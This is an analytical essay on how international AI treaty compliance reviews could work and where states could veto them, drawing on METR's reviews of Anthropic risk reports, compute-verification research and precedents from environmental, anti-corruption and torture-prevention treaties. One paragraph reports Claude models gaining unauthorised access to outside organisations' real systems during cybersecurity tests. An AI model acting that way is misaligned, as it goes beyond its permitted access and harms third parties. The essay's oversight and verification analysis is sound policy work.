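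The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A low rating based mainly on limited capabilities may not last long, since each new model is more capable than the one before.

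The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reviewers could give two verdicts on a state, one on whether it complies with the treaty and one on whether its self-report proves that it does. METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and development (R&D), where AI systems do the work of researchers. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model.

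Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) lists the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a report on a Ukrainian news site. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but METR depends on an invitation and lacks those examiners' legal powers.

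On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents based on a high-access assessment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that existed on 15 July. But they found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator would want to know this, because such a threshold is supposed to prompt action before the danger is serious.

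The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that deep access can come with limits on what reviewers may publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a wider right than the one Anthropic described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out details that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but must largely trust METR's judgement.

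Cotra, who worked on an earlier METR investigation, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evidence for themselves and tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Governments would also want to check the evidence behind a review of a rival state, and would have less reason to trust the reviewers. Some of that evidence would probably have to stay secret, and the less the reviewers published, the more it would matter who they were.

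A company can also find problems it had missed when it prepares for a review. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems of outside organisations on four occasions, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic found in August 2026 while assembling material to share with METR. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

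### The OpenAI dismissals and the White House pledge

All of this depends on employees who are willing to speak openly to outsiders. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

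The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and Korbak responded that talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. Whoever is right, the dispute could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. Homewood and colleagues already list self-censorship among the practical obstacles to reviews. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring each party to protect staff who answer reviewers' questions, and by stating what those staff may disclose and to whom.

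Six US companies promised more outside review in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, one of the signers, describes the commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could honour a pledge worded that way and still choose its own evaluator, decide what the evaluator sees and keep the results private. Anthropic has gone further with METR, and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. If the other signers published comparable reviews, people assessing American regulation would have evidence they did not need to collect themselves. But the pledge binds companies, so the United States would not be in breach of anything if one of them broke it.

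### Chips and training runs

Some treaty rules would set physical limits, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Reviewers can estimate a country's total computing capacity from chip sales, power supplies and satellite images. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that it is much harder to see from outside what the chips compute. A state that wants others to believe its account of a training run has to help them check it.

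Miotti's draft treaty, for example, would ban systems above 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach that limit after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. To check compliance, reviewers would need to know the number of chips, their real speed and the running time, and have some reason to believe the operator's logs. From the logs alone, they could tell that the declared run stayed under the limit, but not whether other chips had been used on the same model.

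*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem similarly. Verifiers must establish that chips are used as declared and within the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper sets out six largely independent methods, or "layers", for doing this.

| Method | What it would contribute | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
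|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Logs of what the chips did | Some versions are common, but technical and security problems remain |
| Network taps | A comparison of data passing between chips with the declared use | Can fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | A check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Can fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
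| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of any kind of violation | Close to ready, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews with personnel | Inconsistencies between accounts | Simple and familiar, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Evidence on any kind of violation | Familiar, but adversarial and hard for third parties to verify |

The methods that rely on people are the most available, because commissioned reviewers could begin interviews immediately if a party let them. The devices could give firmer answers, but Baker and colleagues do not expect states to be able to depend on them until research has made substantial progress. They also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The 29-day run on a thousand chips would fall below that scale, so a treaty with a limit as low as Miotti's would need checks that cover smaller operations.

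Technical checks could make reviews less intrusive. The operator would declare which model, code and data it used. A device that both sides had examined would record the data centre's activity, and a small computing cluster that both sides trusted would repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. The reviewers would learn whether the declaration matched the records without having to read the code or copy the weights. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a developer of such tools, gives examples of claims they might confirm, including that the model running on certain chips is the same one that passed certain tests. A regulator's test report would be much more useful to reviewers if they could confirm that the model tested was the one running.

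Harack and colleagues rate how far states could verify different agreements today and after five years of serious effort, counted from when governments start funding the work. The rating for rules on computing in data centres rises from "no" to "yes", and the rating for a scheme to detect and respond to computing emergencies rises from "no" to "maybe". Rules on AI-enabled weapons improve only from "very limited" to "limited", because states will not open such systems to detailed checks. The ratings are based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

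*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines whether rivals would accept the methods. It discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. A commissioned expert review is presumably oversight-based. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and expect that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and talks with authorities and companies.

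Reviewers would still need judgement even with better instruments, because the facts that are easiest to check may be weak evidence of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on limits to training compute partly for this reason. An agreement might ideally require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, but the paper considers current understanding of AI safety too undeveloped for that. Baker and colleagues also caution that proof of compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose.

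Devices also have to be in place before the period under review. A treaty body that commissions a review in March cannot get power readings for January if no meter was installed by then, so parties would have to agree to the equipment long before anyone suspected a breach.

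## Why would a review need the consent of the party reviewed?

A state is obliged to let outside experts judge its conduct only if it has agreed to this at some point. International law does not require the state's consent again before each review, but many governments want the chance to refuse each time, mainly for political reasons.

### The legal argument

A treaty binds only those who accept it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties and sets out how states make and apply treaties, is based on free consent and good faith. Its Article 34 says that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. A 1986 convention has a very similar Article 34 for treaties that international organisations join. The commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025) describes the rule as a fundamental principle of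 international law, so it would protect the EU as well as states. If some parties to an AI treaty later added a review protocol, a party that stayed out of the protocol would have no obligations to the reviewers.

Reviewers who want to visit a state also need permission to act on its territory. In *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. Experts working for a treaty body are not officials of a foreign state, but if they demanded files or searched a data centre, the host could fairly call that an exercise of power. The host also decides who gets a visa.

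Finally, a treaty body can order a review only if its treaty authorizes it to. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) gives the example of the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body, which has 193 member states and published a report in March 2026 on how AI affects its work. Yet the OPCW cannot make a private AI company submit its model evaluations for outside review, because its members have never given it that power.

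### The Eastern Carelia opinion

The Permanent Court had applied the consent rule in 1923 to a dispute about Eastern Carelia, a Russian region on the Finnish border. Finland said that Russia had promised the region autonomy when the two countries made peace at Dorpat in 1920. Russia replied that the region's autonomy was an internal matter, which it had mentioned at Dorpat only for information. The Council of the League of Nations asked the court for an advisory opinion, which would not be binding. Russia, which was not a League member, refused to take part.

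The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) declined to give an opinion. It held that no state has to submit a dispute to mediation, arbitration or any other kind of peaceful settlement without its consent, and Russia had never consented. The court also needed to establish what the two sides had agreed at Dorpat, and without Russia's help it would be at a "very great disadvantage". It reasoned that even an advisory opinion would in substance decide the dispute. Four judges disagreed and thought an opinion was possible.

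This precedent would give a government only weak grounds for resisting a compliance review. A review examines how one party carries out a treaty and need not settle a dispute between two states. According to Burton (2019), lawyers doubted the opinion's weight almost immediately, although states have often invoked its principle and the International Court of Justice has endorsed it. Crespi Reghizzi (2021) traces the issue of consent through later cases, including *Peace Treaties*, *Western Sahara* and *Chagos*. In all three, the court gave an advisory opinion over the objections of a state directly concerned.

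A treaty can satisfy the consent rule. In the same opinion, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state can consent either "once and for all", by freely accepting an obligation, or in a single case. League members had consented in the first way by accepting the League's founding treaty. A state that ratified an AI treaty with compulsory reviews would likewise have already consented to them.

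### What outsiders can review without asking

Nobody needs a government's permission to read its published laws, budgets and court rulings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how outsiders can even learn a good deal about hardware this way. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres that hold about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though this does not always reveal where the chips are.

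Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a wider search could find more. But satellites may miss data centres that draw less than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Finding the chips also does not reveal what they compute, which Harack and colleagues point out is much harder to see from outside.

A treaty body needs authority under its treaty to issue an official finding, even when it relies on public documents. A university could publish the same analysis without that authority, but governments would find the university's version easier to ignore.

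### Why governments want to be able to refuse

The power to refuse a review makes a treaty less risky to join. For AI, a mild review that the United States and China accepted might achieve more than a strict one that they rejected. However, the parties that break the rules have the most reason to refuse. The other parties could then have favourable reports on states they already trusted but none on the state that worried them.

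Governments also want to protect military and commercial secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that each additional measure of assurance about a rival's AI work may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves doubt about compliance. Companies have similar worries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper therefore recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters and carefully protecting trade secrets.

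A government hiding a breach can also claim that it needs secrecy, and reviewers who have not seen the files cannot tell whether the claim is honest. Under managed access, reviewers check one fact while the host shields unrelated secrets. This would address a genuine need for secrecy without letting the host cancel the whole review.

Some governments will suspect the reviewers of bias or spying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft that centres on a coalition led by the United States and China, requires the inspectors for a challenge inspection to be approved by both the inspected party and the party that demanded the inspection. This keeps out a hostile team, but a state could also block the inspection by rejecting every candidate. The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing on a list of acceptable reviewers before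 any dispute arises.

Consent can also improve the review. Officials who want it to succeed can explain their files and find the right people to interview. The Permanent Court could not expect such help from Russia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. But reviewers who go only where they are welcome will mostly see countries with little to hide. A treaty body could at least publish each refusal. A refusal would not prove a breach, since an innocent state may also have secrets, but it would give the other parties a reason to ask questions.

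### The 1963 dispute over inspections

Negotiations on a nuclear test ban, which began in 1955, show what can happen when states want a rule but cannot agree on access for inspectors. Instruments in other countries could detect tests in the air but could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

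The Soviet Union initially wanted a veto over all the important operations of the control system, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The United States insisted that inspections be as automatic as possible. In 1961 the Soviet government proposed that three administrators, one neutral, one Western and one Communist, run the system by unanimous decision. Western governments thought this would paralyse the system, and the Soviet Union eventually dropped the idea. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often argued that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying. He also complained that the American plan would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

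By late 1962 the two sides were arguing over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States had asked for 12 to 20. Its negotiator, Arthur Dean, mentioned eight to ten in informal talks without an interpreter, but the Soviet side apparently understood two to four. Khrushchev accepted this supposed offer in December. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) corrected the figure and offered precautions to keep inspectors from spying on their way to a site. Khrushchev replied that inspection was not really necessary, and that the Soviet Union would allow two or three a year only for the sake of an agreement.

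The two sides met ten times in January 1963 before the Soviet government broke off the talks, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, saying that the Soviet Union opposed even a single inspection in principle and had not offered two or three as a basis for bargaining. His position helps to explain why the talks made so little progress.

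By April the Western governments had lowered their demand to seven inspections, while the Soviets offered three. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that this gap "should not be impossible to resolve", and raised the idea of a quota covering several years. Their letter, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), also describes a deadlock in which Khrushchev wanted to settle the number first, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to start with how inspections would work.

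In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which both sides believed they could check with their existing systems. They finished it within ten days, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. The treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. That same month the United States began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests.

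Daley argues that the figures of three and seven inspections reflected political rather than technical judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The United States lowered its demand partly because of new technical information, but seismology could not establish that seven inspections were enough and three were too few. An AI treaty that fixed a yearly number of reviews would face the same difficulty.

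The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the 1963 treaty now has 125 parties, which fits the argument that states join more readily when they do not have to admit inspectors. But France and China never signed it, and the negotiators avoided inspections only by leaving out the tests that required them. Governments drafting an AI treaty could make a similar compromise by regulating the construction of large data centres, which outsiders can see, but not what the chips compute.

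### One company in three states

With AI, the evidence may be spread over several countries. Suppose a company based in state A trains a model in a data centre in state B, and a customer in state C runs the model on its own computers. All three states belong to a treaty that limits training compute and requires governments to supervise developers and users. Without advance consent, reviewers would need these permissions:

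| What reviewers want to check | Where the evidence is | Which state must consent | Who else could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether A's regulator supervises the company | The regulator's files in A | A | Nobody, though the files may contain company secrets |
| What the company knew about the model's risks | The company's offices in A | A | The company |
| How much compute the training run used | The data centre in B | B | The data centre's operator, and the company for its own logs |
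| How the customer uses the model | The customer's records in C | C | The customer |
| What the governments and companies have published | Public sources | None | Nobody |

Reviewers could therefore fail to get the evidence even if a government welcomed the review. If A agreed but B refused, the reviewers could read the regulator's files in A but could not inspect the chips in B that trained the model. A's regulator could not force B to give access either. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, a domestic regulator has authority over companies at home but limited reach beyond its borders. A's regulator might order the company to hand over its own copies of the training logs, unless B's law prevented the company from sharing them.

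If B had not joined the treaty, it would have no duty to help. Daley notes that even an agreement between the United States and China would depend on cooperation from other states that host chips, cloud services and parts of a training run.

Drafters also have to decide which state is responsible for the run. According to the text published by the U.S. Department of State, each party to the 1963 treaty must prevent banned tests at any place under its "jurisdiction or control", and must not encourage or take part in them elsewhere. If an AI treaty used the same wording, B would be responsible for a run over the limit in its data centre. A would be responsible only if its government had encouraged the run or taken part in it. The treaty could make A responsible too by requiring each party to control the companies based on its territory, wherever they train their models. Reviewers would then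 have reason to examine both governments.

### What the company can refuse

The treaty binds none of the companies in the example, so unless domestic law requires otherwise, the developer can refuse reviewers access to its offices, its internal records and an unreleased model. It cannot stop anyone from reading what it has published. It also cannot take back test results that the regulator already holds, although confidentiality laws may prevent the regulator from sharing them.

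Each state therefore has to turn its own consent into a legal duty for companies. *Article IX* of the draft agreement against superintelligence similarly requires each party to empower a domestic agency to penalise researchers and organisations for banned research, and to pass any laws this needs. A law on reviews would have to specify who the reviewers are, require companies to admit them and produce records, protect the secrets they see, and set penalties for refusal. In some countries, a company could still insist on a court order. State A would need such a law for the developer, state B for the data centre's operator and state C for the customer.

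Daley describes how this could work for large training runs. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the parties would receive a narrow set of these records, or reports of chip use, and compare them with chip inventories. It would request managed access only when the evidence suggested a breach.

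Existing laws require much less. California's SB-53 and the EU's AI Act require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing risk, Sofi reports, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027. None of these laws specifically covers the companies' tests of whether a model could help someone make weapons. Reviewers could read the published frameworks without anyone's consent but would need further legal powers to see the records behind them.

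If A had promised reviewers access to its companies but never passed the necessary law, the developer could lawfully turn them away. A would then be in breach, because Article 27 of the United Nations convention on treaties does not let a party use its domestic law to excuse a failure to carry out a treaty. The reviewers could report that breach even if they had learned nothing about the model.

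## At which points can a party say no?

A review can need the state's permission for up to six steps: opening the review, appointing particular reviewers, entering the country, seeing confidential material, publishing the report and proposing follow-up measures. A state that permits one step may still refuse the next. Older treaties suggest that a review can still go ahead without entry to the country if the evidence is in documents. A veto does more harm when it lets the state block a complaint at the start or delay the report at the end.

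Four treaties divide these permissions in different ways. The Aarhus Convention covers the public's rights to environmental information, to a say in decisions and to go to court. Its parties adopted their review procedure in 2002, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) published it as *Decision I/7 Review of Compliance* (2004). The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sets out its rules for handling non-compliance in *Non-compliance procedure* (1998). The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2009) sets out the terms of the review mechanism for the UN Convention against Corruption. The Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture and Inhuman or Degrading Treatment* (1987) provides for independent experts to visit places of detention.

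Members of the Aarhus and torture committees serve in their individual capacity. Under the other two treaties, governments review each other, but the drafters of an AI treaty could apply the same consent rules to reviews by outside experts.

| Does the state have to agree? | Aarhus Convention | Montreal Protocol | Convention against Corruption | Torture convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To open the review | No, but a new party can bar public complaints for up to four years | No | No, but it can defer the review by a year | No |
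| To accept particular reviewers | No | No | No, but it can ask for a new draw, normally twice at most | Not for committee members, but it can exceptionally refuse an expert or assistant |
| To let them enter | Yes | Yes, by inviting them | Yes | Agreed on joining |
| To show them confidential material | Yes, the committee can only request it | Yes, the committee can only request it | Yes, the reviewers can only request it | Agreed on joining, with regard to national law and professional ethics |
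| To publish the report | No | No, but the report leaves out confidential information | Yes for the full report, and it must also agree the text of the public summary | Yes, though the committee may make a public statement if the state fails to cooperate or to improve |
| To accept follow-up measures | Yes for the committee's recommendations between meetings of the parties | No, the parties decide | It reports its own progress in the next phase | No for recommendations |

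A state can still ignore a recommendation that it had no power to block.

### Aarhus: complaints that a state cannot stop

The Aarhus compliance committee began with eight members. Governments and environmental organisations can nominate candidates, and the parties elect them. Another party, the secretariat or any member of the public can bring a case. The committee must consider a complaint from the public unless it is anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or incompatible with the convention or the procedure.

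A state can refuse such complaints for up to four years, but only if it gives notice within twelve months of joining. Other parties and the secretariat can still bring cases against it while the refusal is in effect.

The government has five months to reply after it receives a complaint. The committee can ask for more information, hold hearings, consult experts and use anything relevant that people send it. It needs the state's consent only to gather information on that state's territory. A refusal hardly hinders the committee if the complaint is about a statute or a court ruling, which anyone can read. It would matter much more if the complaint were that officials had never opened a file.

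If people who complain fear punishment or harassment, the committee must keep their identities secret, even from the parties. An AI treaty would need a similar rule to get evidence from employees of AI companies or regulators.

The public has used the procedure often. Case 32 dates from 2008 and case 128 from 2015, which suggests that the committee received almost a hundred public complaints in between. Its work from 2004 to 2014 fills a casebook, *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Andrusevych and Kern, 2016).

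The committee can take years to issue findings. It issued findings against the EU in March 2017 in a case dating from 2008, according to EU Monitor, a website that follows EU policy. In another case concerning the EU, from 2015, it issued findings in March 2021. The EU could not veto either set of findings, so removing vetoes does not by itself make reviews quick.

The committee's findings then go to the Meeting of the Parties, where a government and its allies can put up the most resistance. Between meetings, the committee can advise a state after consulting it, but needs the state's agreement to make recommendations or request a timetable for compliance. If the state refuses, the committee has to wait for the next meeting. The parties can then recommend measures, declare that the state is not complying, issue a caution or suspend its special rights under the convention.

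Findings become an official, binding interpretation of the convention once the parties endorse them, according to an EU document on EU Monitor, but endorsement can take years. The findings of March 2017 were still awaiting it four years later. For the parties' 2025 meeting, the Council of the EU wanted to postpone the decision on Poland's compliance, arguing that parties needed enough time to examine draft decisions before adopting them. That is a reasonable request, but it also shows that a state may not need its own veto if it belongs to a large group that can ask for a delay.

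### Montreal: waiting for an invitation

The Meeting of the Parties elects ten parties to the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee for two-year terms. The committee normally meets twice a year. Other parties and the secretariat can bring a case, but members of the public cannot. A party can also report itself if it has tried in good faith to comply and failed. It has some reason to do so, because the committee exchanges information with the fund that gives developing countries financial and technical help.

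A government cannot stop a case by staying silent. If another party makes a complaint, the government has three months to reply, and the secretariat sends a reminder if it doesn't. The file goes to the committee within six months of the complaint, with or without a reply. The accused party may take part in the discussion but not in drafting or adopting the recommendations, even if it sits on the committee. Anyone can request the final report, which must leave out information that the committee received in confidence.

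The committee can gather information in a country only "upon the invitation of the Party concerned". An earlier draft (UNEP, 1991) would have let it send members "with the consent of the Party in question". A government could refuse a visit under either wording, but under the draft the committee could have proposed one, and the government would have had to give an answer that the other parties might have heard about. Under the invitation rule, the committee has to wait for an invitation or hint that it wants one, and a government that never invites it has not formally refused anything.

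Visits that require the party's invitation are a weak safeguard against hidden breaches, such as the undeclared production of the banned gas CFC-11 that scientists later traced from atmospheric measurements. They work better for a party that has reported itself and wants help, since that party gains from showing the committee its problem. The procedure's text shows where governments hold a veto but not how often they have invited the committee in, so drafters of an AI treaty should not take it as evidence that states will admit reviewers. At the least, drafters could let reviewers request a visit and require the party to answer in writing.

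No state can reject individual members of the committee, but the parties have to agree on who sits on it. They scheduled an extraordinary meeting in 2026 about its membership, according to UNEP's list of decisions. A long dispute over seats could hold up every case, so an AI treaty might let members stay on until the parties elect their successors.

### Anti-corruption reviews: stuck after the visit

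Every party to the Convention against Corruption must undergo review, in an order drawn by lot. The two reviewing states are also drawn by lot, and one comes from the party's own region. The state under review can ask up to twice for new reviewers to be drawn, or more often in exceptional circumstances. It can also defer the review to the following year if it has a "reasonable justification".

The United Nations' *Overview of the review process* (2011) shows that 11 of the 34 states chosen for the first year deferred their review, and that four others volunteered to go early in their place. A one-year deferral does limited harm, because the state cannot use it to avoid review altogether.

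Governments have generally accepted visits. By September 2011, 20 of the 26 first-year reviews had included a country visit, and one had included a joint meeting in Vienna. A visit had been requested in two more, and there was no indication either way for the other three. *Celebrating 10 Years of the UNCAC IRM* (2020) counts 237 country visits and joint meetings between 2010 and 2019.

But the terms of these visits are mild. UNODC's rules call for a "non-intrusive" process, forbid ranking countries and keep the information confidential. The host government plans the visit, which lasts three to four days on average. *Meaningful, transparent and inclusive UNCAC implementation reviews* (2025), by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups, reports that some governments invited only a few friendly organisations. Others had officials in the room while groups spoke to the reviewers.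 A treaty body that asks only for permission to enter may therefore hear little criticism. It should also ask to choose whom it meets and to speak to them in private.

Most problems arise later. Under UNODC's terms, a review should ideally take no more than six months. The second cycle covers preventing corruption and recovering stolen assets. As of November 2025, the UNCAC Coalition could not find a review in that cycle that had met the target. The completed reviews had taken 5.3 years on average. The quickest took between a year and a year and a half, and the slowest took nine.

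| Stage of the second-cycle review, November 2025 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Before the country visit | 25 |
| After the visit, but not finished | 77 |
| Completed | 77 |
| Unknown | 13 |

Three times as many reviews were stuck after the visit as before it, partly because the report becomes final only when the reviewing states and the state under review agree on it. Drafting and translation also take time. In UNCAC Coalition's *Yearly NGO briefing on the margins of the 17th IRG* (2026), the secretariat names two main causes of delay, which are slow approval of summaries and reports and states taking too long to submit their self-reports. The secretariat counted 131 executive summaries finished in the second cycle by June 2026 and another 17 awaiting approval.

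Negotiations over the text can last a long time even if no one refuses to sign. According to UNCAC Coalition's *Annual UNCAC NGO briefing*, some summaries had been "nearing adoption" for more than a year because of discussions about including reforms made after the country visit. A government can fairly ask for credit for a new law, but if the reviewers have to wait for its agreement, they may still be discussing that law when the next reform is made. A treaty could avoid this by setting a closing date for evidence and printing later reforms in the government's comments.

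The veto over publication has done less harm than one might expect from the rules. Full reports stay confidential unless the state decides to publish them, but 48 of the 77 states with completed reviews had published theirs by November 2025. Only 13 had published their self-reports. The summaries are always public. But because governments choose which full reports to release, the 29 unpublished ones may well include some of the most critical.

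Delay also makes publication less attractive. Some states told the coalition they were reluctant to publish old documents because these would give an outdated picture of their anti-corruption work. A government can therefore help delay a report and later use its age as a reason to keep it private.

The parties have changed little about the reviews for the next phase. Reviews will begin in 2027, and publication of the full reports will remain voluntary, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM*. The secretariat has suggested a timetable of 13 months, more than twice the original target. A special session adopted the key review documents in November 2026, according to Huter (2026) in *Coalition Welcomes The Adoption Of Of The Documents For The Next Phase*.

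### Torture prevention: open doors and closed reports

Under the torture convention, a state agrees to visits once, when it joins. It must admit the committee to any place within its jurisdiction where a public authority detains people, and it cannot exempt itself through a reservation. The committee notifies the government that it intends to visit and may then go to any such place at any time. Its members can move around freely and interview detainees in private.

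Under the convention, the government can object to the time or place of a visit only in exceptional circumstances and on five grounds: national defence, public safety, serious disorder in a place of detention, a person's medical condition, or an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. An objection does not cancel the visit. The government and the committee must immediately discuss how the committee can do its work quickly, and until the visit takes place, the government must give the committee information about anyone the committee wanted to see.

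An AI treaty could adopt this rule for data centres and company offices. Governments would probably cite national defence more often than they do for prisons, because some AI developers also work for the military. The treaty could let a government postpone a visit or offer another site for that reason, but require it to preserve all logs and answer written questions in the meantime.

States can also refuse some of the people who visit. The committee must name its experts and assistants in advance, and the state may "exceptionally" refuse one of them. It cannot refuse the committee's own members. This power matters fairly little in a prison visit, but in an AI review the refused expert might be the only person on the team who can read a technical test report. A treaty should therefore let the committee send a substitute with the same skills.

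In return for the state admitting it, the committee keeps everything it gathers on a visit confidential. Its report is also confidential, and the committee publishes it only when the government asks. A government will presumably ask sooner if it likes the report.

This protection is limited, because the committee may make a public statement if the state fails to cooperate or refuses to improve the situation in light of the committee's recommendations. It still cannot publish the report itself unless the state requests it. Two-thirds of the members must vote for a statement, after the state has had a chance to give its views, which would mean 30 votes in a committee of 45. This high threshold makes the power hard to use lightly, and a government can avoid a statement by making some progress.

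This arrangement suits torture prevention better than it would suit AI. Detainees can benefit from a private report if it persuades the prison authorities to change something. The parties to an AI treaty would also want to know whether their rivals were complying, which they could not learn from a private report. A government that had stopped its companies from training very large models would have little reason to keep doing so if it could not read the reviews of its rivals.

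### Two versions of an AI treaty clause

An AI treaty might leave the reviewed state a veto at every point. In plain words, the clause could read:

1. Any party or member of the public may send the review panel a complaint about a party. The panel may open a review if that party agrees.
2. The party may reject any reviewer.
3. Reviewers may enter the party's territory only at its invitation.
4. The party decides which confidential material the reviewers may see.
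5. The report becomes final when the party agrees to the text. The panel publishes it only at the party's request.
6. The panel may recommend follow-up measures only with the party's agreement.

A second version could keep the veto only over entry and secrets. These are the points where governments and companies have the most to fear, and where a refusal does not have to end the review:

1. The panel examines every complaint that comes with supporting evidence, unless it is anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable. It keeps a complainant's identity secret if the person fears retaliation.
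2. The panel chooses reviewers from a list that the parties have approved in advance. The party may point out a conflict of interest, and the panel decides whether to replace the reviewer.
3. The party must answer written questions within five months. If it does not, the panel continues without its answer.
4. Reviewers need the party's consent to enter its territory or see confidential material. A party that refuses must give its reasons in writing and suggest another way to establish the same fact.
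5. The party has six weeks to comment on the draft. The panel decides on the final text and publishes it with the party's comments. The report leaves out secrets but lists every refusal.
6. The panel may recommend measures without the party's agreement. The party must report within a year on what it has done, and it has no vote when the Conference of the Parties discusses the case.

Under the second clause, the panel could not enter a laboratory without the party's permission or make the party follow its advice. The party could only limit what the reviewers learned, and the panel would still decide whether to hold a review and what to put in the report.

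### One complaint under both clauses

Suppose the treaty requires each party's regulator to examine a developer's test results before the company releases a powerful AI model. In January, a company in state X releases such a model. On 1 March, a civil society group complains that the regulator never looked at the results. The group points out that the regulator's public register has no entry for the model. It also has a statement from a former official, who fears retaliation.

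If state X has a veto at every point, it can refuse to open the review, and the complaint ends before the panel has assessed whether it is true. The group can still publish its own evidence, but the government can dismiss that as the opinion of a campaign group.

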